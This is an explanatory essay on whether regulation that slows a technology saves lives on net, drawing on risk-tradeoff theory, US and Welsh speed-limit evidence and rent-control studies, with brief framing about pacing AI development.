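# Does regulation that slows a technology save lives on net? Evidence from speed limits, rent control and drug policy, and what it says about pacing AI

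## What does it mean for a rule to save lives on net?

Many laws reduce a danger by slowing people or firms down. A speed limit slows traffic, a medicines regulator makes companies test a drug for years before selling it, and a licensing authority can delay a power station until its builders show it is safe. Such rules prevent deaths, but they can also cause them, when drivers avoid the slow road and crash on a more dangerous one, or when patients die while a good medicine is still in trials. Net lives saved is the number of deaths a rule prevents minus the number it causes, compared with what would have happened without the rule. Most of the disagreement is about which deaths to count.

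People now ask whether slowing AI would save lives on net, because AI might both save and take a great many lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also called for slower progress so that work on preventing its dangers can keep up. Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, has since announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Such a delay can hold back the cures as well as the dangers.

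### The target harm, the side effects and the world without the rule

The target harm is the harm that lawmakers want a rule to reduce, such as crash deaths for a speed limit. Any other effect of the rule, good or bad, is a side effect. Much of the thinking on how to weigh the two comes from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The book is about risk-risk trade-offs, in which an effort to reduce one danger (the "target risk") raises another (the "countervailing risk"). *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, explains that Graham and Wiener sort these trade-offs by whether the new danger is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. For instance, a speed limit that pushes crashes from a motorway into a village moves the same danger onto different people.

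*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares regulation to medicine, where doctors expect a treatment to have side effects and try to manage them. For airbags, the US road safety regulator counted both the people saved and the people killed. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, a net saving of 1,481 lives. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a net saving of 132. Driver-side airbags therefore saved about 79 people for each one they killed, while passenger-side airbags saved only about five. Wiener prefers developing a "smart" airbag, which could save more children and adults, to weakening the existing one, which would save some children but lead to the deaths of some adults.

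Side effects can also be benefits, and Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, criticize risk tradeoff analysis for neglecting them. Their best example is the limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air but also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust fumes. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will underrate rules that also have helpful ones. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to an analyst who looks only for helpful side effects.

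Finding a side effect also does not show how large it is. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, opponents argued in court that ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so reducing it would cause more skin cancers and cataracts. The court required the agency to examine this, and Rascoff and Revesz report that the EPA judged the extra harm negligible beside the benefit to people's lungs. Chlorine in drinking water may cause some cancers, but a chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* concluded that the extra waterborne disease from using less chlorine would probably overwhelm the benefit.

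All of these counts need a baseline, which OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* describes as "what the world would be like absent the action". (OIRA is the White House office that reviews major federal rules. Its primer summarises instructions from 2003, which the White House (2025) ordered back into force in place of a 2023 rewrite.) This can differ from the year before the rule began. If road deaths were already falling because cars were getting safer, we should credit a new speed limit only with the part of the fall that would not have happened anyway. The same goes for harms. Workers who strip asbestos out of schools risk injury, but Wiener points out that we should count only the extra risk compared with the job they would otherwise have had.

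Nobody can observe the world without the rule, so the analyst has to estimate this baseline. Dale Whittington, writing on the federal guidance, wants analysts to use several baselines routinely, because an analyst who uses only one can choose whichever gives the preferred result. Wiener thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm, but concedes that this is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the regulation.

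### How a rule can cost lives

Offsetting behaviour is people taking more risk because a rule has made them safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous by studying the 1966 US rules that required seat belts and other safety equipment in cars. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, so that they could measure the benefit by comparison. The assistant could not find a benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman proposed that drivers had taken more risks because crashes had become less dangerous to them. On this account, additional deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

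Other researchers mostly found a smaller effect. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited several studies in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Garbacz (1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984) did find some in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, but the protection from the equipment far outweighed it. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* reports that most later tests have also found some, though they relied on aggregate figures, which can't show what any particular driver did. So offsetting behaviour probably exists and probably cancels part of the gain from a safety rule, but later research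 has mostly not supported Peltzman's finding that it cancelled all of it.

Substitution happens when people switch from the restricted thing to another that may be more dangerous. Rascoff and Revesz describe a court case over fuel-economy standards for cars. The challengers argued that stricter standards made large cars more expensive, so more people would buy small cars or keep old ones, both of which protect their occupants less well in a crash. The judge found this persuasive. Costly safety rules for nuclear power raise the same concern, because a country that builds fewer reactors will get its electricity from other sources that have their own dangers.

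Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place or group that the rule does not reach. Esty describes a well-organised neighbourhood that blocks a waste incinerator. That neighbourhood is safer, but the incinerator is then built in one with less political influence. Regulators easily miss this kind of side effect because the people it harms often live outside their jurisdiction and have no say in the decision.

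When something useful is delayed, people lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, including lives saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Regulation may have had nothing to do with that delay, but the case shows that a few years can decide whether a patient survives. Deaths from delay are also the hardest to see, because a death certificate lists the disease as the cause, not the lack of a treatment.

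Some economists would add lost income to the list. Rules cost money and poorer people tend to die younger, so an expensive rule might kill people by making them poorer. Wiener prefers to treat this separately, because anything that lowers incomes, such as a rise in interest rates, would have the same effect, whereas a rule can have deadly side effects even if it costs nothing.

### A ledger with invented numbers

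Suppose a country lowers the speed limit on its motorways, and this prevents 100 motorway deaths in the first year. That figure already accounts for any offsetting behaviour, such as drivers paying less attention at the lower speed. Some drivers now take the back roads, where the limit has not changed, and 30 more people die there. Others switch from cars to motorcycles, which get through traffic faster, and 20 more people die in motorcycle crashes. On net, the rule has saved 50 lives.

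Now suppose the same law makes carmakers certify a new automatic braking system a second time, so it reaches the public a year late. In that year, 70 people die whom the brakes would have saved.

| What the analyst counts | Change in deaths | Net lives saved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways under the new limit | 100 fewer | 100 |
| Back roads (displacement) | 30 more | 70 |
| Motorcycles (substitution) | 20 more | 50 |
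| Late arrival of better brakes (cost of delay) | 70 more | −20 |

A motorway authority that reported 100 lives saved would be right about its motorways. A transport ministry that counted all travel would get 50, and someone who also counted what happened to the brakes would conclude that the law had killed 20 more people than it saved. All three could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the law, because they count different effects. National borders raise the same problem. OIRA's primer tells American agencies to concentrate on effects within the United States and report any others separately, so a rule that moved a danger abroad could look very good in the main total.

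The answer also depends on the period counted. Suppose the first three lines of the table repeat every year, but the brakes are delayed only once. The law has then lost 20 lives on net after one year, but saved 30 after two and 180 after five. If the certification requirement instead makes each year's new safety device a year late, and each delay leads to another 70 deaths, the law loses a net 20 lives every year. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a rule delays one improvement once or slows a whole series of them. OIRA advises agencies to choose a period long enough to cover all the important effects, but no longer than they can reasonably predict. It may be impossible to do both for a new technology.

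### Deaths, years of life and money

Counting deaths treats the death of an 85-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses. Many people think that is right, but others prefer to count life-years (one life-year is a year of life for one person), because a rule can only postpone death. The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose that in the invented example, leaving out the late brakes, the 100 people saved on the motorways had an average of 15 years left to live, while the 50 who died on back roads and motorcycles were younger and had an average of 45. The rule still saves 50 lives on net, but it gains 1,500 life-years and loses 2,250, a net loss of 750.

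Counting life-years instead of deaths can change real comparisons too. A study of New York hospital records, scaled up to the United States, suggested that hospital care caused over 150,000 deaths a year, about three times as many as car crashes did. Wiener adds that the patients were often old and already very ill, so the typical death probably took away fewer years than a typical car crash death. If each of the 32 children killed by passenger airbags would have lived another 70 years, the airbags took away 2,240 life-years. They still saved more life-years than they took if the 164 people they saved had more than about 14 years left each, on average, which seems likely.

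Governments also have to compare lives with money. For this they use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people or governments give up for risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person, and it doesn't imply that a family would accept $10 million for one of its members.

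The US Department of Transportation keeps its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) up to date, and the current figure is $14.2 million per statistical life, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, the 50 lives in the invented ledger come to $710 million, which an analyst can compare with the value of the hours drivers lose by going slower.

In practice, agencies mostly use the same figure for the value of every life. The EPA (2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, grants that an ideal value would reflect the people and the risk involved, including how much life expectancy people would gain, but says that limits on time and resources make this difficult if not impossible. Specialists still disagree about whether a child's death should count for more. When the US regulator of consumer products proposed doubling the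 figure for children, the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for doing so (quoted in Federal Register, 2026).

### Four kinds of rule

The way a rule slows things down is a fair guide to which side effects to look for first. A ban ends the legal supply of something, such as an addictive drug. People may still want it, so the main worry is that they will switch to a substitute or buy it illegally. A test before sale keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and in some cases that it also works. Medicines are the standard case, and the licensing of nuclear reactors and self-driving cars is similar. With these tests, the main worry is what people lose by waiting, which is greater the better the product turns out to be.

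A cap on price limits what a seller may charge. Rent control is the longest-debated example. Researchers rarely measure its effects in deaths, but its side effects are relevant here because landlords and tenants change their behavior in response, and some of those changes hurt people the rule wasn't aimed at. Finally, a cap on speed lets everyone continue, but more slowly. It is the easiest of the four to study because governments have raised and lowered speed limits many times and count road deaths carefully.

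## Do lower speed limits save more lives than they cost?

Lower speed limits almost certainly save lives on the roads where they apply. Researchers disagree about whether they cause more deaths on other roads, and about whether the lives saved are worth the extra time everyone else spends driving. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Congress imposed a national speed limit in 1974, relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995.

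### The American experiment

By the 1960s most American states allowed 70 or 75 mph on their fastest roads. In 1974, during the oil crisis, Congress set a national maximum of 55 mph to save fuel and reduce dependence on imported oil, so any lives saved were a side effect. Road deaths fell sharply that year, but people also drove less, so the lower limit explains only part of the fall. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, later estimated that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974 and 2,000 to 4,000 in 1983 (cited in Farmer, 2019, *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*).

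Drivers came to dislike the limit, and in April 1987 Congress let states raise it to 65 mph on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside cities. Forty states had done so by the end of 1988, while seven in the Northeast kept 55 mph. Congress repealed the national limit in December 1995, and within a year 23 states had raised their limits to 70 or 75 mph.

Researchers have studied the 1987 change the most because it came close to an experiment, with limits rising only on some roads and only in some states. They could compare those roads with rural interstates in states that kept 55 mph, or with similar highways nearby where the limit was still 55. Safer cars would have reduced deaths on all these roads, so a gap in deaths that opened after 1987 probably came from the new limit.

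### 125,000 hours for each life

In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) estimated that the 65 mph limit raised the death rate on rural interstates by about 35%. Speeds rose much less than the limit did, because many drivers had already been breaking the old one. The published version of the paper puts the increase in speed at about 4%, or 2.5 mph.

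An extra 2.5 mph takes a little under four minutes off a 100-mile journey. In the 21 states that raised their limits and had complete records, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, equivalent to shortening roughly two million 100-mile journeys by four minutes each.

The 125,000 hours saved per death equal just over 14 years, counting day and night. It may be fairer to count only waking hours, since drivers are awake, and at 16 waking hours a day the time saved comes to about 21 years. Someone who dies in a crash at 40, and would otherwise have lived to 80, loses 40 years. The time saved would equal the time lost only if the typical victim had about 21 years left to live. Even this overstates the benefit of the higher limit, because it treats an hour in a car as a lost hour of life, although people can talk, listen to music or think while they drive.

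Comparing the time and the lives in money gives a similar answer. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued each hour at the average wage, $12.33 in 1997 dollars, so the 125,000 hours saved per life lost were worth $1.54 million. The states that raised their limits must have thought the time was worth more than the lives. On this reasoning, they valued a statistical life at $1.54 million at most. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so that is about $3 million today, far below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. At the department's figure, the higher limit would be worthwhile only if an hour of a driver's time were worth at least about $114.

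Whether American voters put such a low value on lives is less clear. That conclusion depends on legislators having known how many people would die and having chosen what a typical driver would have chosen. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, find this plausible, because the National Research Council had published the evidence in 1984 and none of the states later went back to 55 mph. But drivers who never read the report could have been just as content with the new limit. The estimates for single states are also very imprecise. They run from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain, so only the average across states is worth taking seriously.

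### Counting the other roads

Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, concluded that the higher limit had reduced deaths per mile driven by 3.4% to 5.1%, counting every road in a state. Nearly all other researchers had looked only at the roads where the limit changed, which Lave and Elias argued was the wrong measure.

They proposed two ways this could have happened, one of which involves the police. The federal government threatened to cut road funding for any state where most drivers broke the 55 mph limit, so state police had a reason to concentrate on the interstates, where speeding was easiest to catch. The National Research Council found that state police spent 29% of their patrol hours on rural interstates, which had only 9% of the deaths. Police chiefs complained to Congress that this took officers away from other work, such as catching drunk drivers. When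 the limit rose, states had less reason to focus on the interstates, and Nevada, for example, reported moving officers to other duties.

The other way is a shift in traffic. At 55 mph, some drivers had little reason to prefer an interstate to a country road. Raising the limit to 65 mph made the interstate faster, and it was also much safer. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) reports 0.82 fatal accidents per 100 million miles driven on Oregon's rural interstates, against 3.76 on its other main rural highways. If the new limit made the interstate 35% more dangerous, a driver who switched to it would still have been far safer. On the Oregon figures, about 9% of the traffic on the other main highways would have had to switch to cancel out a 35% rise in deaths on the interstates. The strict limit had displaced drivers onto more dangerous roads, and relaxing it would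 bring them back.

Lave and Elias tested the idea by comparing the 40 states that raised their limits with those that did not.

| Change in deaths per mile driven, all roads | 1986 to 1987 | 1987 to 1988 | 1986 to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that moved to 65 mph | −4.68% | −1.55% | −6.15% |
| States that kept 55 mph | −0.07% | −2.55% | −2.62% |

The gap over the two years is about 3.6%. Seat belts can't explain it, because belt use rose by about 27 percentage points in both groups. Lave and Elias then analysed monthly figures state by state, allowing for seat belt laws, the economy and long-term trends, and got similar results.

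But the whole gap opened in 1987, when the new limit was in force for only part of the year, and in 1988, the first full year, the death rate fell faster in the states that had kept 55 mph. The traffic evidence is also weaker than it looks. Traffic on rural interstates grew 1.62 times as fast in the 65 mph states as in the 55 mph states, but traffic on ordinary roads also grew 1.36 times as fast. Most of the difference could simply be that people in the 65 mph states were driving more.

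Lave and Elias repeated their case in *Resource Allocation in Public Policy* (1997). It depends on shifts by drivers and police that made other roads safer, and Greenstone (2002), in *A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65-MPH Speed Limit*, found no evidence of either. Without those shifts, the rise in deaths on rural interstates is a good measure of the total effect on deaths.

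The local and statewide results could differ so much partly because rural interstates account for a small share of a state's road deaths. If that share is 9%, a 35% rise there adds only about 3% to the state's total. Death rates can move by that much in a year for unrelated reasons, as they did in the 55 mph states in 1988, so a real rise on the interstates could disappear in the statewide figures. For the new limit to have also caused the statewide fall that Lave and Elias found, it would have had to make all the other roads together about 7% to 9% safer. That seems too much to expect from some extra patrols and a modest shift in traffic. Lave and Elias were right to insist on counting every road, but the speed limit probably didn't cause the fall they found.

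Later evidence makes Lave and Elias's theory less likely still. Farmer, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied the years from 1993 to 2017, when 41 states raised their maximum limits to at least 70 mph. He modelled each state's death rate using its maximum limit, unemployment, share of young people and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and similar roads, and a 2.8% higher rate on all other roads. If the theory held in this period, the other roads should have become safer.

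Farmer estimates that 36,760 more people died over the 25 years than if the limits had stayed where they were in 1993. In 2017 alone there were 1,934 extra deaths, about 5% of all road deaths. But 23,122 of the extra deaths were on other roads, where a state's maximum limit usually doesn't apply. Drivers used to 75 mph on the interstate may go faster elsewhere too. The states that raised their limits may also have differed in ways the model didn't account for, since Farmer had no consistent data on road improvements, safety campaigns or driving rules. The estimate of 13,638 deaths on interstates and similar roads is easier to trust, because the higher limits applied directly to drivers there.

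Each 5 mph increase also saves less time as limits go up. Going from 65 to 70 mph saves at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles, while going from 75 to 80 saves at most five.

### What suits the driver and what suits everyone

Driving faster causes other harms besides road deaths. Van Benthem studied the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington, using hourly traffic speeds, records of every highway accident, daily air pollution readings and California's birth records. He compared highways where the limit had changed with similar ones in the same state, rather than comparing states with each other. For pollution and health, he compared places close to those highways with places further away.

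When the limit rose by 10 mph, traffic went 3 to 4 mph faster, accidents rose by 9% to 15% and fatal accidents rose by 34% to 60%. Near the affected highways, carbon monoxide rose by 14% to 24%, nitrogen oxides by 8% to 15% and ozone by 1% to 11%. Fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by 9%, an increase of 0.07 percentage points in the risk. A count of crash victims would not include these deaths. Infant deaths also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

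Van Benthem then added up the costs, including injuries, damaged cars, fuel, climate change and illness among adults, and compared them with the time saved. The costs of going from 55 to 65 mph were two to seven times as large as the benefits. The range is wide largely because people disagree about how much to value a life and an hour of driving. He concluded that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph, because much slower driving would lengthen trips without reducing fuel use or pollution much further.

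Many drivers wanted to go faster because a driver who speeds up gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the harm. Other people breathe the exhaust, and some of those who die in the crashes are in other cars. Van Benthem estimates that driving faster makes sense for drivers who value their own statistical life at $6.0 million or less. For society as a whole, it makes sense only if that value is no more than $0.9 million, or $2.0 million without the effects on adults' health, which are uncertain. At $4 million, a government would have good reason to refuse a higher limit that drivers had good reason to want. This is the best argument for setting a speed limit instead of leaving the choice to drivers. It also weakens Ashenfelter and Greenstone's reading of the 1987 votes, because a state that gave its drivers what they wanted would have ignored much of the harm to everyone else.

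### Do drivers cancel out the gain?

Drivers can cancel out the benefit of a safety rule by taking more risks, but this is harder with speed limits than with seat belts. A driver who feels safer in a seat belt can go faster, which is what a speed limit restricts. Drivers could still pay less attention at lower speeds or overtake more often. If these risks used up the whole benefit, as Peltzman claimed happened with seat belts, slowing traffic would save nobody.

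Drivers do adjust to danger, but any extra care they took at 65 mph fell far short of cancelling the added risk, since the 35% rise in the death rate already reflects it. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone simply compared speeds with deaths, they found almost no relationship, probably because people slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. When they looked only at differences in speed that came from the change in the law, they found a strong relationship, with a cut of only about 1% in travel time accompanying a 10% rise in deaths.

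Farmer also found that on ordinary roads, each additional percentage point of people wearing belts went with a death rate about 0.3% lower, but detected no effect on interstates and similar roads. The interstate result fits Peltzman's original claim about belts, but the result for ordinary roads, where most road deaths occur, does not. This is consistent with most later tests of his claim, which found only partial offsetting.

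### Wales slows its towns

In a more recent test, Wales lowered the default limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30 to 20 mph on 17 September 2023. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km, while the length with a 30 mph limit fell from 13,100 km to 980 km. Because most streets moved from one group to the other, the Welsh Government counts the two groups together.

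| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads | 1,886 | 1,445 | 1,469 |
| People killed, all roads | 96 | 84 | 91 |
| People killed or seriously injured, all roads | about 1,010 | about 1,100 | 1,207 |

Collisions on the 20 and 30 mph roads were 22% lower in 2025 than in 2022. They had been falling for a decade, so some of that decline would have happened anyway. But collisions on all other Welsh roads rose by about 8% over the same three years.

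That increase could mean that Welsh roads were becoming more dangerous for some other reason, in which case the 20 mph limit did even more good than the 22% suggests. Or drivers may have avoided the slow streets and crashed on faster roads instead, in which case the limit moved some collisions rather than preventing them. Nobody can check this properly, because there are no official figures for traffic by speed limit. But displacement can't have cancelled the whole reduction in collisions, since the total for all roads fell by 9% while traffic grew by 2%.

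The figures for 2026 so far are better. Between April and June, police recorded 378 casualties on the 20 and 30 mph roads, down 35% from 584 in the same months of 2023 (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*). Collisions fell by 37%. Car users have benefited as well as pedestrians. About 400 fewer drivers and passengers died or were injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23 (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers*).

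Lee Waters, the former minister who oversaw the change, told Browning that casualties had not fallen in England or on the Welsh roads that kept their old limits, and that this rules out the idea that casualties were falling anyway. The figures for England support him in the latest full year, when casualties there fell by less than 1%. His claim about the other Welsh roads fits the annual figures but not those for spring 2026, when casualties on all Welsh roads were 25% lower than in spring 2023. About half of Welsh collisions happen on the other roads, so casualties there must have fallen too, probably by more than a tenth.

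Comparisons over a longer period are weak evidence about the new limit's effect. Since 2015, casualties have fallen by 47% in Wales and 29% in England, but most of those years came before the new limit. Casualties fell by 49% in Scotland, where the Welsh law doesn't apply.

Opponents of the limit point to the number of people killed or seriously injured, which rose by 10% in 2025 and was 19% higher than in 2022. The Reform UK party wants to scrap the limit, and Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*, gives a higher count for 2025, 1,361. That is probably an adjusted figure, because Welsh police have been changing how they record injuries. Officers used to judge whether an injury was serious. Now they choose from a list of injuries and a computer works out the severity, which leads to more injuries counting as serious. According to the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's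 update* (2026), one of the four Welsh forces switched in May 2023 and another in November 2025, and statisticians now estimate what the older records would have looked like under the new system.

The change in recording probably explains part of the rise since 2022, but it can't explain much of the rise between 2024 and 2025, because one force had switched before 2024 and the other used the new system for only the last two months of 2025. Britain's transport department, which adjusts for the change, still found a 9% increase in Wales in 2025, compared with 4% in England and a 5% fall in Scotland. So more people probably were seriously injured on Welsh roads in 2025 than in 2024.

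These totals cover every road in Wales, and 60 mph roads have more of the fatal and serious collisions than roads with any other limit, so the totals don't show that the 20 mph limit did harm. On the 20 and 30 mph roads, about 100 fewer people died or were seriously injured in the first 12 months of the new limit than in the year before, according to the Welsh Government's *Police recorded road collisions (in Wales)* (2025). Peters reports that researchers at the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, also found that casualties had fallen on the 20 mph roads.

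The police records have other weaknesses. Many people never report minor crashes. In a 2020 English survey, 55% of those who had been hurt on the roads in the previous three years had not told the police. Officers have sometimes recorded the wrong speed limit for a road, which would put a collision in the wrong group. In October 2026, statisticians also queried the injury records of South Wales Police (Peters, 2026, *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*). The spring figures are provisional, and early counts are often too low.

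The lower limit also delays drivers more than the American one did. A mile takes two minutes at 30 mph and three at 20 mph, so a driver who obeyed both limits exactly would lose a minute per mile. On the interstates, the 1987 change saved drivers only about two seconds a mile. A town limit therefore has to prevent many more deaths and injuries per mile driven to justify the delay, though there are also more pedestrians to protect in towns.

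Police miss very few road deaths, so deaths are the most reliable of the Welsh figures, but there are too few to show much yet. With about 90 deaths a year, chance alone can easily move the total by nine or ten. Five fewer people died in 2025 than in 2022, and seven more than in 2024, so both changes are small enough to be chance. Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that some politicians have blamed the rise since 2024 on the 20 mph limit, a link that road safety campaigners reject.

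## Who gains and who pays under rent control?

Unlike a speed limit, which slows everyone on the road, rent control slows rent increases for people who already have a home, and much of the harm falls on people still looking for one. The benefit starts at once, while most of the harm takes years to appear. The evidence is mostly about money and who gets to stay where they live.

### How a cap on rents works

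The rent controls the United States introduced during the Second World War fixed the rent itself. Most newer ones limit how much a landlord can raise it each year. Suppose an apartment costs $2,000 a month, market rents rise by 5% a year and the law caps increases at 2%. After one year the tenant pays $60 a month less than the market rent, and after ten years about $820 less.

Tenants now have a good reason to stay, because moving would usually mean paying full market rent elsewhere. Some therefore keep apartments that no longer suit them. A widow may stay in a large apartment after her children have left, while bigger families nearby can't find one.

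The owner has a growing reason to sell the apartments to people who will live in them, or to knock the building down and put up something the cap doesn't cover. An owner who keeps renting may spend less on repairs, since plenty of people want a cheap apartment even in poor condition. Little of this happens in the first year, when the gap is only $60 a month and would not pay for a conversion.

Newcomers then find fewer homes to rent, and the remaining ones become vacant less often because tenants stay longer. The newcomers compete for homes outside the cap, which raises rents there. This displaces high rents onto people the rule doesn't protect.

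When rent control begins, the number of homes hasn't changed, so tenants save money and only owners pay. Over the years, the original tenants move away or die and stop benefiting, but apartments sold to people who live in them usually stay off the rental market.

### San Francisco's small apartment buildings

The best evidence on these steps comes from San Francisco. Its 1979 rent control law exempted new buildings, to avoid discouraging construction, and small buildings of up to four apartments where the owner lived. Companies later bought many of the small buildings and sold a share to a live-in owner to keep the exemption. In November 1994 voters narrowly ended the exemption for small buildings, which brought those built in 1979 or earlier under rent control but left newer ones exempt.

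Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2018), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this cut-off as an experiment. They followed people who were renting in small buildings at the end of 1993 and compared those in buildings from 1900 to 1979 with those in buildings from the 1980s, adjusting for each tenant's postcode and move-in year. The two groups moved house at similar rates before the vote, so the gap that opened afterwards probably came from the law. Leaving out buildings from before 1960 gave similar results, so the buildings' age is unlikely to explain the gap.

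| | 1994–1999 | 2000–2004 | 2005 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants without rent control still at their 1993 address | 54.1% | 18.3% | 11.4% |
| Extra share still there with rent control | 2.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Extra share still in San Francisco with rent control | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |

In the early 2000s, about 22 of every 100 covered tenants still lived at their old address. Judging by the comparison group, about 18 of them would have stayed without rent control, so the policy kept only three or four in place. The other 18 paid less rent. But most of the tenants whom rent control kept in their homes would otherwise have left San Francisco, which is what its supporters wanted to prevent.

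The effect was larger for older people and for those who had already lived in their homes for several years. It was also larger for Hispanic and black tenants, whom rent control made 7.1 and 10.7 percentage points more likely to stay at their address, compared with 2.1 points for white tenants. These figures are rough, because Diamond and colleagues had to infer race from names and neighbourhoods, and few of the tenants were black.

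Owners also responded to rent control. California law lets them charge the market rent when a tenant leaves, so they gain most by replacing tenants where rents are rising fastest. In the neighbourhoods where house prices rose most, people who had moved in less than four years before the law changed were less likely to stay if they had rent control than if they didn't. Owners can legally evict tenants to move in themselves or to stop renting out the building, and they can pay tenants to leave.

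By the late 2000s, the law had reduced the number of renters in the covered buildings by about 15%, while the number of owners living there had risen by 8%. The number of renters who still had rent control fell further, by 25%, because some owners had replaced old buildings with new rental homes that were exempt. The converted and rebuilt homes attracted richer people. Judging by their previous addresses, the new residents had incomes at least 18% higher than people in similar uncontrolled buildings.

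The 15% fall applies only to the covered buildings. Small buildings held about 44% of the city's rental homes in 1990, so the loss was at most about 7% of all rental homes. Not all of that loss made housing harder to find, because when a renter buys a converted apartment, there is one fewer home to rent but also one fewer household looking to rent. The number of people living in the covered buildings fell by about 6%, which could be due to chance.

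In a working-paper version of the study, Diamond and colleagues estimated that the lost supply raised rents across the city by 5.1%. They could not measure this directly, so they used a model of how people choose where to live. In the version they prepared for publication, they left out the figure and wrote only that rents "likely" rose. The 5.1% rise is therefore much less certain than the 15% fall.

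The clearest estimates of who gained and who paid come from the same model. Covered tenants gained $2,300 to $6,600 per person a year, or $2.9 billion in total in dollars from when the law began. Higher rents also cost tenants across the city $2.9 billion. People already living in San Francisco bore 58% of that cost and later arrivals bore the rest, so existing residents gained about $1.2 billion on net and later arrivals lost about the same amount. These figures don't include the owners' losses.

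Only existing residents could vote in 1994, not the people who would move to the city later. Rules that protect insiders and harm outsiders tend to be popular for this reason, and AI rules that favour established firms could raise the same problem.

### Cambridge without rent control

In the same month, Massachusetts voters banned rent control statewide, ending a strict system in Cambridge. Autor, Palmer and Pathak studied what happened to property values there in *Housing Market Spillovers* (2014). In their 2012 working paper, they estimated that the change had added about $1.8 billion to the value of the city's housing by 2004, nearly a quarter of the total rise in that period.

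More than half of the gain went to homes that had never been under rent control. Building work explains only a small part of the gain. Buyers apparently paid more to live near buildings that were no longer under rent control, perhaps because different people had moved in. Owners gained the $1.8 billion, but families hoping to buy in Cambridge had to pay more, and tenants lost their protection.

Diamond and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sims (2007), which found that Boston-area towns had more rental homes and better maintenance after rent control ended. This is consistent with the San Francisco results, which show the effects of starting rent control. But ending rent control doesn't exactly reverse those effects, because many owners who could easily escape the rules would already have done so, and the buildings still controlled at the end were probably not typical.

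### What the other studies found

Konstantin Kholodilin, an economist at the German Institute for Economic Research, has collected 206 works on the effects of rent control. He tallies their findings in *Rent Control* (2024), a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market British think tank.

| Outcome | Studies finding a fall | No effect | Studies finding a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
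| Rents in controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Housing supply | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often people move | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 5 | 4 | 13 |

All 14 studies of how well homes suit the people who live in them found that rent control made the match worse. The pattern is much the same among published studies alone.

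A count like this weights all studies equally, regardless of their quality or the size of the effect they found. Kholodilin also warns that he may have missed older and unpublished work, and that studies in languages other than English are underrepresented. Still, so many studies of different places are unlikely to be wrong about the basic pattern.

Rents fell by an average of 9.4% in controlled homes and rose by an average of 4.8% in uncontrolled ones, according to a report on Kholodilin's journal article in Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. If those averages held in a city where a third of rental homes were controlled and all rents started at the same level, tenants as a group would roughly break even. They would lose if fewer homes were controlled and gain if more were, at least until owners began to withdraw homes from the rental market. This is only a rough guide because the two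 averages come from different sets of studies.

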